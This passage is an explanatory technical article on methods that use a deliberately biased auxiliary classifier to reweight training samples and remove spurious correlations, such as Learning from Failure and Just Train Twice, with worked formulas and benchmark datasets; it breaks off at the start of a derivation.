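# Reweighting Training Samples with a Biased Auxiliary Classifier to Remove Spurious Correlations

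## Spurious correlations and the idea of using two classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into classes. It learns from training samples, each of which pairs an input with its correct class, called the label. Any property of the input that correlates with the label helps the classifier during training, even if the property has nothing to do with what the label means. Researchers call the correlation between such an unrelated property and the label spurious, and a classifier that relies on it can fail when the inputs change. One remedy is to train two classifiers and use the first one's errors to determine how much each training sample counts in training the second.

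The usual example of a spurious correlation is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, and roughly 185 show landbirds on water. A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water would be right on 95% of new pictures with the same mix. This high average accuracy would hide the fact that it misclassifies every waterbird on land.

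The problem also occurs in medicine. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) cites networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals rather than on signs of the disease.

### Terms and measures

The background in Waterbirds is a *spurious attribute*, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise when people collect the data. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the correlation between bird and background would appear even in a perfectly random sample of bird photographs and is not a mistake in the data. If only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the correlation between signature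 and label would come from data collection. Whether an attribute is spurious also depends on the task. For someone who wants to sort pictures by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction. Spurious attributes therefore cannot be identified from training data statistics alone, and someone has to specify them or make an assumption that identifies them.

A *group* consists of all samples with the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha et al., 2020) divides samples more coarsely, into two types. *Bias-aligned* samples have the label that the spurious attribute suggests, such as waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and *bias-conflicting* samples have a different label. "Bias" here means only the influence of the correlation, not unfairness, although in some datasets the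 attribute is a person's gender or religion.

Training works by making a number called the loss small. For each input *x* the classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the *cross-entropy loss* of a sample is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label *y*. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Over *n* training samples, the quantity to minimise is

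$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)\bigr).$$

The factor *w<sub>i</sub>* is the *sample weight*. Giving a sample a weight of ten has the same effect on this sum as including it ten times. *Standard training*, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), sets every weight to 1.

Nothing in the formula discourages the classifier from relying on the background. Ye and colleagues explain that when an attribute is closely correlated with the label and relatively easy to learn, standard training produces a classifier that predicts the label from the attribute. In Waterbirds, the background alone is enough to classify 95% of the training images correctly, and the remaining 240 or so put little pressure on the classifier to learn what a waterbird looks like. A large network can also memorise those remaining images one by one, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious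 Correlations, and Confounders* mentions as a particular risk.

Average accuracy does not reveal this failure when the test data has the same mix as the training data, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, and *unbiased accuracy*, the accuracy on a test set in which label and spurious attribute are independent. Nam and colleagues build such a test set by including the same number of samples for every combination of label and attribute. The background-only classifier scores 95% on average, 50% on the unbiased test set and 0% on its worst group. A less extreme classifier that is perfect on three groups and right on 40% of the fourth has an unbiased accuracy of 85% and a worst-group accuracy of 40%. Nam and colleagues report mainly unbiased accuracy and Sagawa and colleagues worst-group accuracy, so figures from the two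 lines of work are not directly comparable.

### Equal weight for every group, and the labels this needs

If every training image has an *attribute label* recording its background, one can correct for the spurious correlation by giving each sample the weight *n* / (*m* · *n<sub>g</sub>*), where *n* is the number of samples, *m* the number of groups and *n<sub>g</sub>* the size of the sample's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then gets a weight of about 21 and a landbird on land about 0.34. Each of the four groups carries a quarter of the total weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird in the weighted data. Sagawa and colleagues use inverse group frequencies of this kind as a baseline for their own method, group distributionally robust optimisation, which also needs attribute labels.

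Attribute labels are the expensive part, and Nam and colleagues point out that annotators must clearly understand the correlation before they can record it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, faced this expense when they assembled 1.8 million online comments to study classifiers of toxic language. Crowd workers rated all the comments for toxicity but marked the identities mentioned, such as genders, religions and ethnicities, in only 450,000. Three quarters of the comments therefore have no attribute label, even though the researchers knew what to look for. Nobody would have paid to annotate metal tokens on X-rays before somebody noticed that the networks used them.

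### A classifier whose errors replace the labels

The two-classifier methods use a deliberately poor classifier, the *auxiliary classifier*, as a substitute for the missing labels. If this classifier relied only on the background, it would classify landbirds on land and waterbirds on water correctly, but it would label all 56 waterbirds on land as landbirds. Its errors on the training set would be exactly the bias-conflicting samples, so no one would have to annotate the backgrounds. Giving these samples larger weights makes the background less useful to the *main classifier*, which trains on the weighted samples and is the only one of the two used afterwards.

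Nam and colleagues and, a year later, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into working procedures, which differ in how they train the auxiliary classifier and how they compute weights from it. *UNMASK* (2026) credits the procedure of Nam and colleagues with removing the need to specify the bias explicitly. That is true of the annotations, but some human judgement remains. Nam and colleagues say so themselves: somebody must still judge whether the attribute behaves as the method requires, though this is a yes-or-no question and much cheaper to answer than a label for every sample. The requirement comes down to three assumptions:

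1. The spurious attribute is easier to learn than the feature that the classifier is meant to use.
2. The training data contain some bias-conflicting samples.
3. The auxiliary classifier fails on a sample because of the spurious attribute and not for another reason.

Ease of learning matters because the auxiliary classifier trains on the same images and labels as any other classifier, and nobody tells it which attribute to rely on. The method works only if it learns the background before the bird. That is plausible for large patches of water or forest, but less so for an attribute as subtle as the feature it competes with. If the auxiliary classifier also learns the bird, it will classify many waterbirds on land correctly, and its errors will no longer identify them. The outcome also depends on how often the attribute matches the label. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations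 with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use a simplified model of network training in which the spurious feature prevails if β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>, where β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the spurious and the intended feature, and α is the share of bias-aligned samples. The spurious feature keeps nine tenths of its strength at α = 0.95 but only a fifth at α = 0.6, where the classifier may learn the bird first even if the background is easy to learn.

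Reweighting requires some bias-conflicting samples in the training set. If every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land, the bird and the background would predict the labels equally well, and there would be no such samples to upweight. Nam and colleagues state the assumption that these samples exist and expect real data to satisfy it. Even then, reweighting only makes existing images count more, and 56 photographs of waterbirds on land are not many to learn from.

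Critics have focused on the assumption about what causes the errors. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) objects that a sample may have a high loss because an annotator mislabeled it, and cites human-annotated image datasets in which up to 40% of labels are wrong. A classifier that uses only the background can't distinguish a landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" from a real waterbird on land. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) raises the same objection to methods that give more weight to samples with a high training loss.

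For example, if 5% of the samples in a two-class problem are bias-conflicting and 10% of all labels are flipped at random, a background-only classifier disagrees with the label on 14% of the samples. About two thirds of these are bias-aligned images with wrong labels. Blurred pictures and unusual species could cause further errors.

### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets. In two of them, researchers added the spurious correlation themselves and could set its strength. *Colored MNIST* consists of handwritten digits with added colour. The label is the digit and the spurious attribute is the colour. In Nam and colleagues' version, between 95% and 99.5% of the 60,000 training images show a digit in the colour paired with that digit; at 99.5%, about 300 bias-conflicting images remain. *Corrupted CIFAR-10* consists of small photographs of ten kinds of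 object. The label is the object and the spurious attribute is a distortion, such as snow, fog or blur, based on the protocols in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019).

*Waterbirds* artificially combines images of real birds and real landscapes. Sagawa and colleagues skewed only the training set. In the test set, and in the validation set that researchers use to choose training settings, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues note that researchers who split a validation set off from ordinary skewed data would not have the advantage of this balance.

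*CelebA* contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each annotated for 40 attributes. The usual label is whether the hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) presents *MultiNLI*, a dataset of 433,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence in response to the first (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017), and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Sagawa and colleagues therefore chose the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence as the spurious attribute.

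The test set *HANS* is used with MultiNLI, but its spurious attribute is word overlap between the two sentences. A classifier that has stopped relying on negation words can therefore still fail on it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the rule "same words, therefore entailment" and 261 that contradict it. They then generated 30,000 new pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The actor paid the doctor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."

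*CivilComments* comes from Borkan and colleagues. In the *WILDS* (2020) version, the label is whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A comment can mention several, so the groups overlap. The division into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples fits this dataset badly. In the full collection, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that refer to homosexual people. Such a mention makes toxicity more likely, but most of these comments are still non-toxic, so a classifier that sees only the mention should predict "non-toxic". Researchers have nevertheless kept using these datasets, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) compares methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

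## How the biased classifier is trained and turned into weights

The auxiliary classifier should predict the label from the spurious attribute alone. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, point out that several methods with different names use such a classifier but rely on different knowledge or assumptions to produce it. Researchers who know the attribute can give it to the classifier directly. Others withhold part of the input, cut training short or change the loss, and rely on the classifier to pick up the attribute by itself. The methods also use different formulas to turn the classifier's output into weights.

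*p<sub>b</sub>* is the probability the auxiliary classifier assigns to a training sample's recorded label, and *p<sub>m</sub>* is the probability the main classifier assigns to the same label. A sample with a low *p<sub>b</sub>* is probably bias-conflicting.

### Known attributes and partial inputs

The earliest procedures, from 2019, dealt with text datasets whose spurious correlations were already known. The label of a MultiNLI pair depends on both sentences, so a classifier that receives only the second sentence and still does much better than guessing must be relying on that sentence's wording, such as negation words.

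Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found the same problem in FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with passages of evidence. The label records whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Annotators had written false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims are in claims labelled "refutes". A classifier given only the claims did far better than chance, but Schuster and colleagues used it only to diagnose the problem and computed their weights by counting phrases.

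Each sample *i* gets the weight 1 + α<sub>*i*</sub>, where α<sub>*i*</sub> is positive. For a phrase *j* and a label *c*, the remaining bias is the share of the phrase's total weight that belongs to claims with that label:

$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_{i:\,j\in x_i,\;y_i=c}(1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i:\,j\in x_i}(1+\alpha_i)}.$$

An optimiser then looks for the values of α that minimise

$$\sum_j \max_c\, b_j^c+\mu\lVert\alpha\rVert_2 .$$

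The first term is small when no phrase is strongly associated with one label. The second keeps the extra weights from growing unnecessarily, and μ sets its strength. If "did not" were the only phrase in the dataset, lowering its share of "refutes" from 83% to a third would require giving the non-refuted claims that contain it about ten times the weight of the refuted ones. Real claims contain many phrases, so the optimiser has to find all the weights together, before the main classifier is trained. The weights that Schuster and colleagues obtained lower the share for "did not" to 35%.

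Counting works when a program can look the attribute up in the text. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, allowed for more complicated attributes by putting a classifier in place of the counts. Their reweighting procedure has three steps:

1. Train the auxiliary classifier on features that predict the label in the training data but should not do so elsewhere.
2. Apply it to the training set and record *p<sub>b</sub>* for every sample.
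3. Train the main classifier on the full inputs, with the weight 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>* for each sample.

A sample with *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.05 gets 0.95. The auxiliary classifier's input features depend on the task. For questions about pictures, it receives only the question type, because "2" is a common answer to "How many ...?" whatever the picture shows. For MultiNLI with HANS as the test set, it receives features describing which words the two sentences share.

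Clark and colleagues included this weight only as a baseline. Their own methods combine the outputs of the two classifiers during training, an approach called a product of experts. They also describe an artificial dataset in which they put a code before the second sentence that matched the correct label only 3% of the time. The code is highly informative because it usually rules out one of the three labels, but it leaves the other two equally likely. Both *p<sub>b</sub>* and the weight are therefore close to 0.5 for 97% of the samples, so training with these weights is close to standard training.

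They also warn about overfitting, since the auxiliary classifier trains on the same samples it is later used to weight. If it memorised them, *p<sub>b</sub>* would approach 1 and the weight would approach 0 even for bias-conflicting samples. This is seldom a problem when the classifier receives only a handful of simple features, but it becomes one when the classifier is a large network that receives whole inputs.

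He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at a similar scheme without explicit weights. They tried three auxiliary classifiers: one that receives only the second sentence, one that receives the words of both sentences without their order, and one that receives handcrafted features such as word overlap, negation and the difference in length. The main classifier learns what the auxiliary classifier leaves unexplained. During training, the two classifiers' probabilities for each label *k* are multiplied and rescaled to add up to 1,

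$$p_a(k)=\frac{p_b(k)\,p_m(k)}{\sum_j p_b(j)\,p_m(j)},$$

and the loss is −log *p<sub>a</sub>*(*y*) for the recorded label *y*. Only the main classifier's parameters change.

This amounts to reweighting because it changes each sample's gradient, which determines how far the sample moves the parameters. In standard training, a sample pushes up the main classifier's score for the recorded label with a strength of 1 − *p<sub>m</sub>*. Here the strength is 1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*(*y*). At the start, when the main classifier gives all labels equal probability, this equals 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*, the weight Clark and colleagues use. Later it depends on both classifiers. With two classes and a main classifier that gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the strength in standard training would be 0.1. If the auxiliary classifier also gives the label 0.9, the strength is about 0.012, equivalent to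 a weight of 0.12. If the auxiliary classifier gives it 0.1, the strength is 0.5, equivalent to a weight of 5. He and colleagues also tried a cruder variant that drops every sample the auxiliary classifier gets right and trains on the rest, which amounts to weights of 0 and 1.

The choice of partial input is a compromise. He and colleagues concede that the words of two sentences carry some of the meaning even without their order, so a classifier that does well on them is not relying on spurious correlations alone. Work on fact-checking has kept to a narrower input, the claim alone. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses it for the auxiliary classifier on FEVER. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a later method that also trains a claim-only classifier, but subtracts its output from that of a second classifier instead of computing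 weights.

### A copy of the main classifier, trained on a small subset

All of these procedures require knowing in advance which words or features to isolate. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tried to avoid this requirement in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. They started from the observation that a large pre-trained language model quickly picks up surface patterns when it has few samples to learn from. To test this, they added a code indicating the label to some MultiNLI sentences, but made the code wrong in a minority of them. Early in training, the model almost always followed the code, even when it was wrong.

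They therefore train a copy of the main classifier on a small random subset and use it as the auxiliary classifier for the remaining samples. It has not seen these samples, so it cannot have memorised their labels. For MultiNLI, the subset contains 2,000 of 392,000 sentence pairs, or half a percent. The weight is again 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*.

The biased classifier trains on the subset several times because a single pass leaves its predictions too uncertain. After one pass over 5,000 samples, most of its predictions had a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 expected from random guessing among three labels. The weights would then be around 0.6 for samples it classifies correctly and around 0.7 for many it misclassifies, a difference too small to have much effect on the main classifier. Three passes over 2,000 samples produced confident predictions.

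Utama and colleagues chose the subset size and the number of passes by a rule that uses only training data. The auxiliary classifier should be right on 60% to 70% of the unseen training samples, and more than 90% of its predictions should have a probability above 0.9. They tried subsets of 500 to 2,000 samples and one to five passes. For question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates, 500 samples and four passes were enough.

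By design, the rule selects a poorly calibrated classifier. A well-calibrated classifier that was more than 90% confident on nearly every sample would be right at least 81% of the time, but the selected one misclassifies 30% to 40% of unseen samples, mostly with high confidence. Some of these samples will be difficult sentence pairs that have nothing to do with a spurious correlation. The classifier's outputs are useful for sorting samples into easy and hard, but they are not estimates of how often the spurious attribute occurs with the label.

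Most of the other samples get weights close to zero, so the main classifier loses much of what it could have learned from them. Utama and colleagues reduce this loss by annealing, that is, by changing the weights gradually during training. At step *t* of *T*, they replace the auxiliary classifier's probabilities for the labels by

$$\tilde p_b(j)=\frac{p_b(j)^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_k p_b(k)^{\alpha_t}},\qquad \alpha_t=1-t\,\frac{1-a}{T}.$$

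The exponent starts at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and falls to the chosen minimum *a*. An exponent below 1 brings the probabilities closer together. For example, the auxiliary classifier might give one of three labels a probability of 0.95 and the other two 0.025 each. With *a* = 0.8, the value in all of Utama and colleagues' main experiments, the 0.95 falls to about 0.90 by the end of training. The weight of a sample with that label rises from 0.05 to 0.10, while that of a sample with one of the other labels falls only from 0.975 to 0.95. The ratio between the two weights halves, from about 20 to 10. With *a* = 0, all samples would end up with equal weights, as in standard training. Utama and colleagues recommend 0.6 or 0.8 and advise against values as low as 0, because the main classifier can still learn the spurious correlation in the last part of its training.

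They also mention that the auxiliary classifier occasionally learns nothing and guesses at random. This is easy to notice and can be fixed by drawing another subset and training again.

### A loss that mutes the hard samples

*Learning from Failure* uses the whole training set and changes the loss instead. Nam and colleagues had followed the losses during standard training on images such as the coloured digits. The loss of bias-aligned samples quickly falls to almost nothing, whereas the loss of bias-conflicting samples first rises and comes down only afterwards. The generalized cross-entropy loss is meant to reinforce what the auxiliary classifier learns in this early phase:

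$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p_b^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As *q* approaches 0 this becomes −log *p<sub>b</sub>*, the ordinary cross-entropy (CE), and at *q* = 1 it is simply 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*. Its effect on training shows in the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=-p_b^{\,q-1}\frac{\partial p_b}{\partial\theta}=p_b^{\,q}\left(-\frac{1}{p_b}\frac{\partial p_b}{\partial\theta}\right)=p_b^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

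The generalized cross-entropy loss multiplies each sample's ordinary cross-entropy gradient by *p<sub>b</sub><sup>q</sup>*, where *p<sub>b</sub>* is the probability the biased classifier assigns to the sample's label. With *q* = 0.7, this factor is 0.93 for an easy sample with *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.9 and 0.20 for a hard one with *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.1. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the hard sample would push its label's score nine times as strongly as the easy one (0.9 against 0.1). Under the generalized loss, it pushes only about twice as strongly (0.18 against 0.093), and easy samples are far more numerous.

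The effect is self-reinforcing. In a problem with ten classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so all samples start with the same factor of 0.2. Once the network begins to use the colour, *p<sub>b</sub>* rises for the bias-aligned digits, and their factor rises with it. The factor for the bias-conflicting digits stays near 0.2 or falls below it, so they have less and less influence on training relative to the bias-aligned ones.

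Zhang and Sabuncu proposed this loss in 2018 for data with noisy labels, where ignoring samples that do not fit is helpful. Nam and colleagues used their value of *q* = 0.7 without tuning it. When Liu and colleagues later ran *Learning from Failure* for comparison, they tuned *q* on each dataset and chose 0.5 for Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.1 for MultiNLI and 0.00001 for CivilComments. At 0.00001 the factor is practically 1 for every sample, so the auxiliary classifier for CivilComments was in effect an ordinary one.

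The auxiliary and the main classifier train side by side. For each small batch of samples (256 images in the experiments of Nam and colleagues), the procedure updates the auxiliary classifier with the generalized loss, then updates the main classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and the weight

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B+\mathrm{CE}_D},\qquad \mathrm{CE}_B=-\log p_b,\quad \mathrm{CE}_D=-\log p_m .$$

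When a sample is equally hard for both classifiers, its weight is 0.5. The weight approaches 1 when the sample is much harder for the auxiliary classifier and 0 when it is much harder for the main one.

For example, a digit in its usual colour, with *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.95 and *p<sub>m</sub>* = 0.70, has losses of 0.051 and 0.357 and a weight of 0.13. A digit in an unusual colour, with *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.05 and *p<sub>m</sub>* = 0.30, has losses of 3.00 and 1.20 and a weight of 0.71. The bias-conflicting digit therefore counts between five and six times as much.

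This ratio changes as the main classifier trains, even if the auxiliary classifier has stopped changing. If the main classifier improves and gives both digits a probability of 0.9, the weights become 0.33 and 0.97, and the ratio falls to 3. If the auxiliary classifier then raises its probability for the bias-aligned digit to 0.999, that digit's weight drops to about 0.009 and the ratio rises to about 100. The rarity of bias-conflicting samples affects the weights only through the two losses, so the weights are not guaranteed to balance the data.

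Losses also fluctuate from one update to the next, so Nam and colleagues compute the weights from a moving average of each sample's loss, with a decay of 0.7. They gave the weight formula itself no hyperparameters, to limit how much human knowledge the method needs.

### Early stopping and a repeated error set

Liu and colleagues considered both the special loss and the simultaneous updates unnecessary, and thought that the updates made training less stable. *Just Train Twice* needs only standard training, and does it twice:

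1. Train the auxiliary classifier on the full training set for *T* epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data).
2. Collect all the training samples that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Make a new training set that contains every sample in the error set λ times and every other sample once.
4. Train the main classifier on the new set.

The weight is λ for an error and 1 for everything else. In a two-class problem with λ = 100, an image with *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.49 counts a hundred times, while an image with 0.51 counts once. The advantage of ignoring the auxiliary classifier's confidence is that its probabilities can be badly wrong as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold. With λ = 1, the method is the same as standard training.

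The method depends on stopping the auxiliary classifier at the right time. If it trains for too long, it memorises the bias-conflicting samples and the error set empties, but if it stops too soon, its errors are not very informative. The useful value of *T* is 60 epochs for Waterbirds, 1 for CelebA, and 2 for MultiNLI and CivilComments. These values differ partly because the datasets differ in size. Sixty epochs of Waterbirds come to about 288,000 images and one epoch of CelebA to about 163,000. On Waterbirds, the auxiliary classifier also trains with a low learning rate and a strong penalty on large parameters, which makes memorising harder.

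Liu and colleagues set λ to 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 6 for the two text datasets. If the Waterbirds error set consisted of exactly the 240 or so bias-conflicting images, repeating them 19 times would match the 4,555 others. At λ = 100 they would make up 84% of the new training set, although a real error set also contains other images. Liu and colleagues selected both *T* and λ by the main classifier's worst-group accuracy on a validation set, rather than deriving λ from the strength of the correlation. The validation set needs attribute labels, so the method still requires some of them.

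For the text datasets, they also let the two classifiers use different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters. The best combination on both datasets was plain stochastic gradient descent for the auxiliary classifier and the more elaborate AdamW for the main one.

The error set stays fixed once it is built. Liu and colleagues tried replacing it at regular intervals with the main classifier's current errors. On Waterbirds, replacing it every 10 or 20 epochs worked clearly worse than replacing it every 30 or 50. This is probably because a group drops out of the set once the main classifier has learned it, and the classifier can then forget that group.

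### Inputs with corrupted content

Early stopping and special losses both rely on the assumption that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the intended feature. Puli and colleagues instead use knowledge of which content in the input is meaningful. They destroy that content and train the auxiliary classifier on what is left. If the shape of the bird is gone and the classifier still predicts the label better than chance, it must be using something else, such as the background.

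The corruption has to remove the content and spare the spurious attribute. Replacing an image with random noise would remove both, and painting over every bird would require somebody to outline the birds first. Puli and colleagues look for corruptions that a program can apply to any image or sentence:

- *Patch shuffling* cuts the image into squares and puts them back in random order. With squares of 14 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a jumble of 256 pieces, in which water still looks like water but no bird has a recognisable outline.
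- *Masking* blanks out the region where the object usually is. The largest mask they tried, 196 pixels wide, covers about three quarters of the image.
- *Filtering* removes low frequencies or bright pixels. They developed this with chest X-rays in mind, where the task is to detect an enlarged heart and the heart appears as a bright, even area.
- *N-gram shuffling* does to sentences what patch shuffling does to images, by rearranging short runs of words. "Jon speaks but Bob does not" can turn into "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which has the same words and the opposite meaning.

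Another way to corrupt the input is to hide the first sentence of a MultiNLI pair, as He and colleagues did. This removes the relation between the sentences, but also any sign of word overlap. An auxiliary classifier trained this way can pick up the negation words but will miss the overlap that HANS tests, whereas shuffled sentences preserve both cues. The choice of corruption therefore determines which correlations the weights can correct. A corruption can also leave too much of the real signal intact. For example, a patch that contains a webbed foot still identifies a waterbird, and this will happen more often with larger patches.

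The main classifier always trains on intact inputs. Puli and colleagues plug the auxiliary classifier into existing methods, among them *Just Train Twice*, where its errors form the error set. In another method, called NURD, it supplies the weight

$$w=\frac{p(y)}{p_b},$$

where *p*(*y*) is the share of training samples with label *y*. In a version of Waterbirds with equally many waterbirds and landbirds, 90% of them on the matching background, an auxiliary classifier that used only the background would give *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.9 for the bias-aligned images and 0.1 for the others. The weights would be 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. The bias-conflicting images are a tenth of the data and would then carry half of the total weight.

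Someone still has to choose the type and size of the corruption. Puli and colleagues tried patches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 pixels and selected the size the same way as each method's other settings. For *Just Train Twice*, this again means using validation data with attribute labels. They suggest including the uncorrupted input among the options, so that the search can select the original method if no corruption helps.

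### Clipped inverse probabilities, phased in

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, return to the generalized cross-entropy loss but train the auxiliary classifier on its own, for a limited number of epochs *T*<sub>bias</sub>, and leave it unchanged afterwards. The weight is

$$w=\min\!\left(\frac{1}{p_b},\,\gamma\right).$$

The next section gives the statistical argument for using the inverse probability, 1/*p<sub>b</sub>*, as the weight. With two classes, it is closely related to the older weight, 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*. If *p<sub>b</sub>* is 0.95 for bias-aligned samples and 0.05 for bias-conflicting ones, their weights are 1.05 and 20 with the inverse probability, and 0.05 and 0.95 with the older formula. The ratio is 19 in both cases. With ten classes, the remaining probability of 0.05 is spread over nine labels. If it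 is spread evenly, *p<sub>b</sub>* is about 0.0056 for a bias-conflicting sample, and the ratio is about 170 with the inverse probability but only about 20 with 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*.

The limit γ is necessary because an inverse probability can become very large. Without it, a sample with *p<sub>b</sub>* = 0.0001 would count 10,000 times, and that sample might be mislabeled. To choose γ, Do and colleagues consider Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting samples. Bias-aligned samples outnumber these by about 200 to 1, so γ = 200 gives both groups the same total weight if the auxiliary classifier is perfect. They also tried values from 50 to a million, and 200 worked best on bias-conflicting test images.

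Do and colleagues describe this setting as full removal of the bias, but that is not quite right for ten classes. A single digit would still hold half of each colour's weight, when its share should be a tenth. The unclipped inverse probability for the bias-conflicting samples would be about 1,800. Outside artificial datasets, nobody knows the share of bias-conflicting samples in advance, which they list as a limitation of their method. They recommend a larger γ when the auxiliary classifier is imperfect, to compensate for bias-conflicting samples to which it gives a fairly high probability.

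*T*<sub>bias</sub> raises the same problem as the stopping time in *Just Train Twice*. On Colored MNIST, an auxiliary classifier trained for too long began to recognise the digits, and one trained for fewer than about ten epochs had not yet learned the colours properly.

Two further steps make the training of the main classifier manageable. Do and colleagues first rescale the weights so that the largest is 10. With γ = 200, a bias-aligned sample then has a weight of 0.05. Since almost all samples are bias-aligned, the main classifier would spend most of its time on tiny updates and learn slowly. Do and colleagues therefore start with the same weight β for every sample and move to the final weights in a straight line over *T*<sub>anneal</sub> steps:

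$$w(t)=\beta+\frac{t}{T_{\text{anneal}}}\,(w-\beta).$$

This is the reverse of the annealing in Utama and colleagues, where the weights start far apart and move closer together. Both schedules are meant to let the main classifier learn more from the bias-aligned samples. Do and colleagues allow this at the beginning, before the network has learned useful features, while Utama and colleagues allow it towards the end. Starting with equal weights lets the main classifier learn the spurious correlation first, so the later weights have to undo it. Making the weights more equal at the end can bring the correlation back when no training remains to correct it.

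Do and colleagues also compared weighting the loss with drawing samples at random in proportion to their weights. The two have the same effect on average, but weighting the loss usually worked better. They attribute this to sampling making the training data less varied, because it repeatedly draws the same few bias-conflicting images and leaves out many of the others. *Just Train Twice* also repeats images, but it still shows each of the others once per epoch.

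### The procedures side by side

The settings in the last column come on top of the usual ones, such as the learning rate.

| Procedure | Source of the auxiliary classifier's bias | Weight of a sample | Fixed or updated | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | None; counts of phrases in the claims | 1 + α | Fixed before training | Penalty μ on large α |
| Clark and colleagues | Known attribute or partial input | 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>* | Fixed | Choice of features |
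| He and colleagues | Partial input, unordered words or handcrafted features | No explicit weight; influence shrinks as *p<sub>b</sub>* approaches 1 | Changes with the main classifier | Choice of features |
| Utama and colleagues | Brief training on a small subset | 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>* | Auxiliary classifier fixed; weights move closer together | Subset size, epochs, minimum exponent *a* |
| Nam and colleagues | Generalized cross-entropy | CE<sub>*B*</sub> / (CE<sub>*B*</sub> + CE<sub>*D*</sub>) | Updated with every batch | *q* |
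| Liu and colleagues | Early stopping | λ for errors, 1 for the rest | Fixed | *T*, λ |
| Puli and colleagues | Corrupted input | *p*(*y*) / *p<sub>b</sub>*, or λ for errors | Fixed | Type and size of the corruption |
| Do and colleagues | Generalized cross-entropy for a few epochs | min(1/*p<sub>b</sub>*, γ), rescaled | Auxiliary classifier fixed; weights phased in | *T*<sub>bias</sub>, γ, β, *T*<sub>anneal</sub>, *q* |

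## Derivation: which weights remove the correlation

With ten labels, one of these formulas gives a bias-conflicting sample about 20 times the weight of a bias-aligned one, and another gives it about 170 times the weight. The right ratio depends on the purpose of the weights. If the purpose is to make the spurious attribute useless for predicting the label in the weighted data, probability theory determines the weights almost completely.

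### Replacing one factor

Let *y* be the label of a training sample, *a* the value of its spurious attribute and *x* the input. The probability of the three together is a product:

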